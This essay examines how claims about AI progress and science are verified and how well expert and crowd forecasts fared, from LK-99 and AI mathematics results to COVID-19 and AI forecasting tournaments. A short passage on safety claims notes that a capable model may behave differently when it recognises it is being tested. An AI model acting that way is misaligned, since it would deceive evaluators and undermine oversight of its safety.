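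Commentary follows within hours, mostly from people who haven't tested the claim and often can't. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) describes learning by email from a fellow mathematician that OpenAI had settled a problem he had once tried to solve. Other experts then discussed the news by email, and his colleague began planning an online seminar, so Kalai quickly heard from people who could judge the proofs. A columnist in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) also heard quickly about AI's mathematical results, but could not remember whether the news had come from Reddit, Twitter or "some random blog".

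A benchmark score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised second place on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Readers noticed in the small print that Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena then tested the version that the public could download, which ranked 32nd.

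### A superconductor claim that lasted three weeks

On 22 July 2023, a team led by a start-up in Seoul posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. The team claimed it was a superconductor, a material that carries current with no resistance, at ordinary pressure and temperatures up to 127 °C. All confirmed superconductors need extreme cold or very high pressure. The team also released a video of a silvery disc wobbling over a magnet, which looked like the levitation that superconductors produce.

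Within days, pseudonymous users in Russia and China claimed to have made LK-99, and more levitation videos appeared, most of them fake. On 31 July, one laboratory reported that its sample showed no strong magnetic effect. The same day, a theorist in California posted calculations suggesting that LK-99 had "flat bands", energy levels in which electrons move slowly and sometimes superconduct. The calculations seemed to support the claim, but they assumed a crystal structure that nobody had verified. On 1 August, a Chinese university team posted a video of a speck of LK-99 partly levitating, and by the next day it was the most watched video on the site Bilibili.

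People also bet on the outcome. Manifold, a play-money site, had more than 5,000 traders on its main LK-99 question, according to its *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor* (2023). The odds of a successful replication reached the 40s to 50s on two real-money sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought too few informed people had bet to outweigh those excited by what they saw on social media. The claim's failure doesn't by itself make a price of 45% wrong, but most specialists were much more doubtful at the time, so the odds probably followed the excitement.

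The sites also asked different questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, the forecasting site Metaculus showed much lower odds, probably because it asked whether the first replication would succeed, while others asked whether any would. On another Metaculus question, *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023), users gave a 52% chance that anyone would publish an attempt before 4 August, and someone had by 1 August. A reader who saw only "52%" could easily have mistaken it for the chance that LK-99 worked.

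Dan Garisto reported in Nature that August that laboratories had explained the evidence piece by piece. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist who worked in finance, noticed that one edge of the disc in the video seemed to stick to the magnet. He glued iron filings to a pellet of graphite and filmed it doing the same thing. On 7 August, a team at Peking University found that its own samples half-levitated because they were magnetic in the way iron is, though weakly.

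Interpreting the electrical evidence took a different kind of expert. The Seoul team had reported that LK-99's resistivity dropped tenfold at 104.8 °C, to 0.002 ohm-centimetres. That is still more than 1,000 times the resistivity of copper, and a superconductor's should be zero. Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, recognised the temperature because copper sulfide, an impurity that forms during LK-99 synthesis, changes structure at about 104 °C. On 8 August, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared samples containing 5% and 70% copper sulfide and found the sudden drop only in the 70% sample.

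On 14 August, 23 days after the first preprints, researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart reported that they had grown pure crystals of LK-99. The crystals were purple and transparent, and they barely conducted electricity, which refuted the claim that the material was a superconductor. In November, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues in Houston completed the explanation in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), reproducing all the odd measurements and tracing them to copper sulfide.

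The Seoul team had published a recipe that any well-equipped laboratory could follow in a few days, so dozens of groups could test the claim. The team declined to give a Korean committee its own sample, but by then that hardly mattered. Most claims about AI don't come with instructions for reproducing them, and a company may keep its model private or a researcher may withhold the data.

### The paper that MIT disowned

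In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper about 1,018 materials scientists at an unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams before the others, which would have made this a rare experiment on how AI affects research. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Major newspapers covered the paper, and two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. Acemoglu had won a Nobel Prize only weeks earlier.

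In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his questions, so they took them to MIT, which investigated. On 16 May, MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

The correction took about six months, longer than it took for LK-99, although the paper's results were just as surprising. Economists could judge the statistics but had little idea how many new materials a laboratory normally finds. Nobody could ask the company, because the paper didn't name it. MIT, citing privacy law, never explained what was wrong with the data, so the public had to trust its judgment, as many had earlier trusted Acemoglu and Autor.

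### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind more than 1,000 problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. He lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of those had been solved years earlier.

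In October 2025, an OpenAI researcher accurately announced that GPT-5 had found a 20-year-old paper that solved a supposedly "open" problem. A few days later, colleagues wrote that they had used the model to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open", which was also accurate but easier to misread. On 17 October, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, described these as ten "previously unsolved" problems, which was false because the solutions had already been published. Nobody had invented anything, but the claim had become false after being reworded twice within the same company.

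Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained what his label meant. Weil deleted the post within about a day. The correction was fast because the problems were numbered, the older papers were public, and Bloom, who knew the list best, happened to see the post.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a technical report on its V3 model in late December 2024. It reported that the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In the same passage, DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

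On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Commentators repeated that a Chinese firm had matched American laboratories for less than $6 million. On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. That same day, analysts who had read the V3 report pointed out that the figure left out some costs. Four days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips over its history.

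No one has shown that the figure was wrong, but people mistakenly compared the cost of one training run with other companies' entire budgets. The correction had been in print for a month before the panic, in the same document they were quoting. The cost figure can't account for the whole fall, though, because investors also had reason to sell when R1 was good and anyone could download it.

### The sceptics' mistake

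Bloom was right about GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems. Many people went further and took the episode as proof that AI could look up mathematics but not do it. AI's record gave them some reason to think so. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that only a few years ago people mocked AI models because they could not reliably multiply. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remembers people gloating about it.

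Other mathematicians had begun to reconsider before October. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had thought the models too error-prone then started trying them out. Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them did not guarantee success in research, but it did show that the models' failures in 2023 were a poor guide to their abilities in 2025.

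The general dismissal lasted less than a year. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade AI proofs, and that four AI systems between them got a passing grade on seven of ten problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

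The next results concerned problems that specialists had spent careers on. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 24 November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that, on many-sided shapes in high dimensions, one can always get from any corner to any other along fairly few edges, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. On a cube, three edges are enough. In 2010, Kalai had run an online project in which mathematicians tried and failed to settle the question together. Specialists didn't agree on the likely answer, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

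djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in about six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. In 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 of the top 300, and people working alone resolved seven.

Some sceptics fell back on the view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be done by searching through many cases. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which if anything suggests the opposite. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Some of OpenAI's results are on both lists, so the two counts are not fully independent.

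Enthusiasts were still making mistakes. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's analysis but asserts that people have produced "just 95 mathematical proofs" since 2000. Mathematicians publish thousands of proofs every year. The number could only be right for a short list of famous problems, and the blog left out that condition, much as commentators had left out DeepSeek's condition.

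Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it had results on roughly 9% of them, and 63% of those results were full solutions. Anyone who saw only the 372 papers would have overestimated how often the model succeeds, even though every success was real.

The sceptics had treated thousands of people repeating Bloom's correction as strong evidence about AI in general, when it was one piece of evidence about what one model had done in one week. It didn't show what later models would be unable to do. The sceptics' error also took longer to correct than Weil's. Weil had named ten problems, so Bloom could refute him in a day, but "AI can't do real mathematics" has no date by which it can be judged false, and nobody has to delete it. A minister who concluded in October 2025 that such announcements were hype would have had no particular occasion to reconsider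 before the wave of results arrived. Forecasts with dates and probabilities would have helped by providing one.

### Why a machine-checked proof stops a cascade

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. Anyone can download the file and rerun the check, so nobody has to trust the author, the author's employer or the first people to comment.

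Suppose mathematicians came to believe a new proof was wrong through a cascade like the doctors' earlier, with clues that are each right 70% of the time. Their belief would rest on only two clues, so the odds would be about 5.4 to 1 against the proof. Now suppose, pessimistically, that Lean accepts one wrong proof in 1,000 and every correct one. If it accepts this one, the odds become 1,000/5.4, or about 184 to 1, in the proof's favour. A reasonable person would then believe the proof, even if everyone else had said it was wrong.

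According to Techno | Phil | oSoph, the written proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to tens of thousands of pages and would take people many months to read. But Lean checked a formal version in under 48 hours, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. Lean also verified the Hirsch result.

Many results don't have such a check yet. Only 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), citing the site Retraction Watch, notes that the company withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day of the release. The corrections were quick, but they came after publication. Outsiders can't use Lean to check a proof that a company keeps secret, as AI companies have done with some findings about encryption.

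Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. At the time of the October release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Such mismatches do occur. In November 2025, an AI system from the company Harmonic produced a Lean-checked proof of an Erdős problem, and Vlad Tenev, the company's executive chairman, celebrated the solution of a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years. Bloom then pointed out that the wording on his website allowed an easier version than the one in the original paper, and the AI system had correctly proved only the easier version.

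Translating problems into Lean takes human judgment, and most of that work remains to be done. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for AI agents to attempt, of which 1,939 (about 3%) have a statement in Lean. The site uses a proof checker to decide what counts as a solution. It also publishes failed attempts in a "graveyard", with the reasons they failed, while few private networks keep any record of their failures.

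Lean would not have caught Weil's error of October 2025. The ten solutions may all have been correct, but they weren't new, and a proof checker doesn't check who proved something first. Disputes about credit have continued for the same reason. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, describes an argument from that September over how much one solution owed to earlier human research. OpenAI's agents had reached the solution in 88 hours. Lean also can't assess whether a result matters. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected no direct practical use from the October results, but thought that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do a great deal with them.

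### Claims about jobs, productivity and safety

A proof checker can't verify a claim that AI raises productivity, because the claim depends on facts about people. Someone has to decide what counts as output, measure it, and work out what would have happened without AI. The disowned MIT paper appeared to have done all this. Readers couldn't tell from its argument whether the data set was real or invented, because the argument would have been the same either way.

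Honest measurements also go out of date. In July 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, published an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster, so a survey would have wrongly shown a speed-up. Sceptics often cited the result as evidence about programmers in general, though METR had warned against that. When METR tried again with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up. But many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI, so METR lacked a reliable control group.

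Claims about jobs are even harder to check. If firms hire fewer young programmers in a year when AI improves and interest rates rise, both could be responsible. Economists can compare occupations that use AI more with those that use it less, but the answer depends on how they group the occupations. None of this work can be finished in the day or two when an announcement gets most of its attention.

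Safety is the hardest of these to check, because a claim that a model is safe covers situations nobody has tried. One dangerous act can refute the claim, but harmless tests cannot prove it, however many there are. A capable model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Outside testers can reduce the uncertainty if the company gives them access. Without access, people can judge the claim only by how much they trust the company or the critic, which is when cascades are most likely.

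### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has become stricter about what it accepts. On 31 October 2025, its computer science section announced that it would take review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The moderators explained that AI tools had made such papers quick to write. They were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and most were little more than annotated lists of references. arXiv described this as enforcing its existing policy, because it had never officially accepted either type and had let some in at the moderators' discretion.

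In January 2026, arXiv also made it harder for new authors to submit. Until then, an email address at a university or research institute had often been enough. First-time authors now generally need an established author in their field to endorse them.

These rules would not have stopped any of the three errors of 2025. The MIT paper and DeepSeek's report were research papers presenting new results, which still don't need peer review, and Weil made his claim on Twitter. The rules do save readers' time, but people who write about AI safety and policy often use position papers, and some of them will now wait months for a conference or publish on a blog, where nobody screens anything. The endorsement rule also makes publishing on arXiv depend more on knowing someone in the field.

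## How accurate expert and crowd forecasts were

Anyone can check a forecast that has a date and a number against what happened, so forecasts are the clearest evidence of how much experts and crowds knew in advance. Researchers collected thousands of forecasts during the pandemic, and some now do the same for AI. Most people in these studies expected fewer deaths or slower AI progress than occurred, and they were overconfident.

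### How to score a forecast

The most common method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the probability as a number from 0 to 1, subtract it from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result. For a forecaster who says 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

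Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time is calibrated and averages 0.16 on them. If she rounds those predictions up to 100% to sound decisive, her average worsens to 0.20, so she does best by saying what she believes.

The Brier score is less useful for events that people thought very unlikely. If an event happens after one forecaster called it 2% likely and another called it 0.02% likely, they score 0.96 and 1.00, although the first forecaster thought it 100 times as likely. Some researchers therefore score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which separates these two forecasts clearly.

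For quantities such as deaths, researchers usually ask forecasters for a range. If forecasters are 75% sure of each range, about three-quarters of the ranges should contain the true number. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow and the forecasters are overconfident.

### British experts and the public in April 2020

For the best-known British survey, reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to predict the course of the COVID-19 epidemic to the end of 2020. Almost all the answers date from 7 to 12 April, when the virus was killing hundreds of people a day in the UK. The experts volunteered through social media and included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists. The researchers also looked separately at the 524 laypeople who scored highest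 on a numeracy test.

| Median forecast for the end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |

The official death toll passed the experts' median forecast on 6 May, less than a month after they gave it. Germany's death toll passed the public's median mid-March forecast for the end of the year even sooner, after 16 days. Among people who took the British survey *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* in March, healthcare workers forecast better than others, but both groups greatly underestimated the size of the epidemic.

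The public's forecasts of deaths seem to have been only a little less accurate than the experts'. But the typical layperson expected about a 25th of the true number of infections and more than three times the true share of infected people to die, and these two mistakes partly cancelled out. The experts were much closer on both, so they understood the disease better than their death forecasts suggest.

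The public's median of 20,000 deaths was also a familiar number. On 17 March, Patrick Vallance, SAGE's chair, had told MPs that keeping deaths below 20,000 would be a good outcome. Nobody asked the respondents where their figures came from, but if many of them were recalling Vallance's, the 2,086 answers contained much less information than that many independent estimates would.

The experts were overconfident too. The death toll fell inside only 36% of the ranges they were 75% sure of, compared with 16% for numerate laypeople and 10% for all laypeople. On average, 1.8 of an expert's four ranges contained the right answer, when three should have.

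The survey may exaggerate this overconfidence. People gave a single estimate before they gave a range, which tends to make ranges too narrow. All four questions also concerned the same epidemic, so one surprise could make many ranges wrong at once. About 41,000 people had died by the end of August, so someone who predicted the first wave perfectly but didn't expect a second would still have given an estimate that was far too low.

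Still, overconfidence is common well beyond this survey. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which professionals gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. In every study, the ranges contained it less than 90% of the time. The direction of the error varies. Published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high, and in four of seven "best case" scenarios the predicted death toll was higher than the actual one.

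The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who advised policymakers and gave interviews more often were also more overconfident. Confident people may seek out attention, or officials and journalists may prefer them. Either way, ministers are likely to hear from experts who are more confident than experts in general. By contrast, intelligence analysts were underconfident in an analysis of more than 3,500 of their forecasts, perhaps because they have to answer for their mistakes, which a friend who texts a minister rarely has to do.

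### American modellers from February to May 2020

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, started earlier and surveyed experts more often, questioning specialists in modelling infectious disease 13 times between 18 February and 11 May 2020. Forty-one experts took part in total, about 19 in a typical week, and the organisers sent the results to state and federal health agencies. They combined the answers by averaging probabilities, so if one expert gave a 10% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and another gave 50%, the pooled forecast would be 30%.

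Early in the week, the experts in each survey predicted how many confirmed cases the country would have by Sunday. Their pooled forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys, but the errors averaged out at only 2.5% in the other nine. The weekly feedback that the experts began to get in March probably helped, but the question also got easier. The total could more than double in a week in early March, but by May it was growing by only a little over 10% a week.

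The experts were also overconfident in March, when good forecasts would have been most useful. Recchia and colleagues report that the pooled forecast had an 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 cases by 29 March, but the true count was 139,061. The count exceeded the highest number that 15 of the 18 experts thought possible. A wider 90% range from the same surveys did contain the true count in all 13 weeks. Presumably the few experts with very high estimates widened that range, and a majority vote would have discarded their views.

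The same experts did better at forecasting deaths for the whole year. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The recorded total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The year's deaths depended more on how contagious and deadly the virus was than weekly case counts did, since those depended heavily on how quickly laboratories expanded testing, which epidemic experts had no special ability to predict.

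In early March, the surveyed experts' estimates of how many Americans had already caught the virus were close to those from the models available at the time, but most later reconstructions were 100 to 1,000 times higher. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the experts may have relied on those early models. If so, the agreement was not independent evidence that the estimates were accurate.

The experts also predicted how many cases three states would have if they did or didn't loosen restrictions. The researchers report much smaller errors for the scenario each state came closer to following, but they had to decide afterwards which scenario that was. They count Georgia as not having loosened because it told vulnerable people to stay at home for longer, although it had just let gyms, hairdressers and restaurants reopen.

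### Superforecasters and Metaculus

Good Judgment, which Tetlock co-founded, sells forecasts by superforecasters. On 20 February 2020, they gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later. WHO had counted about 234,000 by then, so their Brier score was 0.94. Nearly all of the roughly 76,000 confirmed cases at the time of the forecast were in China, where new infections were falling. The superforecasters seem to have extended that trend and given too little weight to undetected outbreaks elsewhere. One miss doesn't show that their 3% forecasts were badly calibrated in general.

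Metaculus is open to anyone, and most of its users are not disease specialists. In early May 2020, its users and the American modellers both forecast US COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. The Metaculus median was 197,000 and the modellers' was 256,000, which was closer to the recorded 336,802. Both groups' 80% ranges contained that number, but the Metaculus range, 120,000 to 460,000, was about a third as wide and so more useful to officials. Recchia and colleagues also cite a comparison covering several pandemic questions in which Metaculus users beat the modellers. They conclude that specialists forecast better than the average person but not necessarily better than practised amateurs.

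Crowd forecasts look more accurate when researchers score them on every question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but the forecasts were consistently biased in some very important areas. Good forecasts on thousands of routine questions can give a platform an excellent average even if its forecasts about a new disease are poor.

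### People against computer models

From autumn 2020, governments could choose from dozens of computer models, and several teams tested whether people could forecast better without one. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's combined forecast had 11% less error than the models' combined forecast for cases, but 26% more for deaths. Other teams found a similar pattern.

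| Place and period | Weeks ahead | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, October 2020 to March 2021 | 1–4 | People better | Models better |
| United States, January to June 2021 | 2–3 | About equal | Models better |
| UK, May to August 2021 | 1–4 | People better | Models better |

The American results come from *Chimeric forecasting*, which recruited its human forecasters from Metaculus and Good Judgment's public website. Predictions of cases improved when their forecasts were added to the models', but predictions of deaths changed little. The British ranking, from *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, is the least certain of the three because it depended on how the researchers calculated the error. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, which reviews the German, Polish and British comparisons, reports that the pattern stayed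 the same when researchers counted only self-declared experts.

This is likely because deaths follow cases by a few weeks at a fairly steady rate, so a model can calculate them from infections that have already happened. Future cases depend on holidays, new rules and how frightened people are, which forecasters can learn from the news but models usually can't. A crowd outperformed models on two American flu seasons but did worse than models on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to the Americas. People may have had little experience with it to draw on, as with COVID-19 in early 2020.

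### When an average beats its members

Most of these studies combined many forecasts into one, and a simple identity shows when that helps:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − spread of their forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance of each forecast from the group's average. Because the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, though the best individual forecast may still be more accurate.

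Averaging forecasts barely helps when everyone is wrong in the same direction, as most of the British experts were about deaths. Suppose the truth is 50 and two forecasters say 20 and 30. Their squared errors average 650, and the average forecast of 25 still has a squared error of 625. If they say 20 and 60 instead, their squared errors average 500, but the average forecast of 40 has a squared error of only 100.

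During the pandemic, the American modellers' pooled forecast ranked in the top half of the group on 36 of 44 questions but was rarely the best. Giving more weight to experts who had done well before made no clear difference, because the same people did not keep doing well.

The largest test of forecast accuracy involved computer models. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a university laboratory in Massachusetts started in April 2020, collected forecasts from 110 models over its first two years and combined them every week, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the combined forecast of deaths was the most consistently accurate from April 2020 to October 2021. Of the 27 models that took part regularly, about a third failed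 to beat a baseline forecast that deaths in the coming weeks would be similar to those in the latest week. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts made 20 weeks ahead than for those made one week ahead.

Combining forecasts had a smaller advantage when there were fewer models and less time. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020, mostly for one and two weeks ahead. The combined forecasts did well, especially at giving ranges that contained the outcome, but did not clearly beat the individual models.

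Averaging forecasts also failed at turning points. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. Their 95% ranges contained the true number less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. Many models relied on the same recent case counts, so they all erred together at the start of a wave.

Adding members can even make a group's forecasts worse, because a wide spread of forecasts doesn't help if most of it comes from members who are bad at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the top ten programs came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. When the organisers combined all 274 programs, the gap grew to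 12.08 points.

### Social scientists' predictions

Journalists also asked psychologists how the pandemic would change society, and those predictions were much worse than the epidemiologists'. In spring 2020, a team led by Cendri Hutcherson and Igor Grossmann (2023) asked 717 social and behavioural scientists and 394 other Americans whether things such as loneliness, prejudice and political polarisation would rise or fall. When checked six months and a year later, the scientists' predictions were about as accurate as guessing and no better than the public's. Scientists who considered themselves experts on a particular subject did no better on it. Yet members of the public told the team they expected psychologists to be more accurate on such questions than most other scientists.

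Grossmann and his colleagues (2023) then ran two tournaments that gave researchers a better chance by supplying past data. In these, 86 teams of social scientists forecast measures such as life satisfaction and racial bias month by month for a year. On average, the teams did no better than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, and simple rules such as "use the historical average" often beat them. This time, teams that had published on the subject were more accurate, as were teams that used simple models.

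The disease experts may have done better than the public because they could look up an early estimate of the death rate, while nobody had a comparable figure for how a lockdown affects prejudice. Social scientists also rarely learn whether their predictions came true. A government adviser on how the public will behave in an emergency may therefore appear as credible as an epidemiologist but have little ability to forecast.

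### The 2022 AI tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, who debated their forecasts and could revise them. They finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores on the first 38 questions whose answers became known, out of 172 in total.

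Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability they assigned to what actually happened on the mathematics olympiad and on three benchmarks.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
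| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the specialists thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, although both groups' Brier scores were similarly poor, at 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Someone deciding in 2022 whether to prepare for fast progress could reasonably have ignored the superforecasters' estimate of one in 43, but perhaps not the specialists' estimate of one in 12.

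These four misses are weaker evidence against superforecasters than four independent misses would be, because all four questions depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss on all of them. Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the specialists expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

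Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such rules.

People who scored well on the 38 short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than people who scored badly. The scores therefore didn't show whose long-term warnings to believe, which the organisers had hoped to learn. A politician can't use a good record on benchmarks to choose between an adviser who fears catastrophe and one who doesn't.

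Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters who explained their answers had assumed the test would be hard and had not extrapolated the existing trend.

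### A panel of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, participants include more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's agents solved one of the others in autumn 2026, about a year after the survey. The experts were right to think a solution by 2040 was more likely than not, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance were the same every year, their forecast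 would imply only about a 6% chance of a solution in the first year, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given that year an even lower chance.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question used METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a model from Anthropic at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had made more than four-fifths of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of the year within three weeks of the survey opening.

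The survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defines as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

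The expert figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. They also gave 2065 as the year by which the chance reaches 75%, again assuming that AGI arrives this century, which implies an overall chance of 60%. Interpolating between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This is a rough calculation, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

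Small differences in wording have led to misinterpretation elsewhere in the panel. An early question described a world of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose it as the best description. The panel's report presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the two are different, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of panellists to call it rapid.

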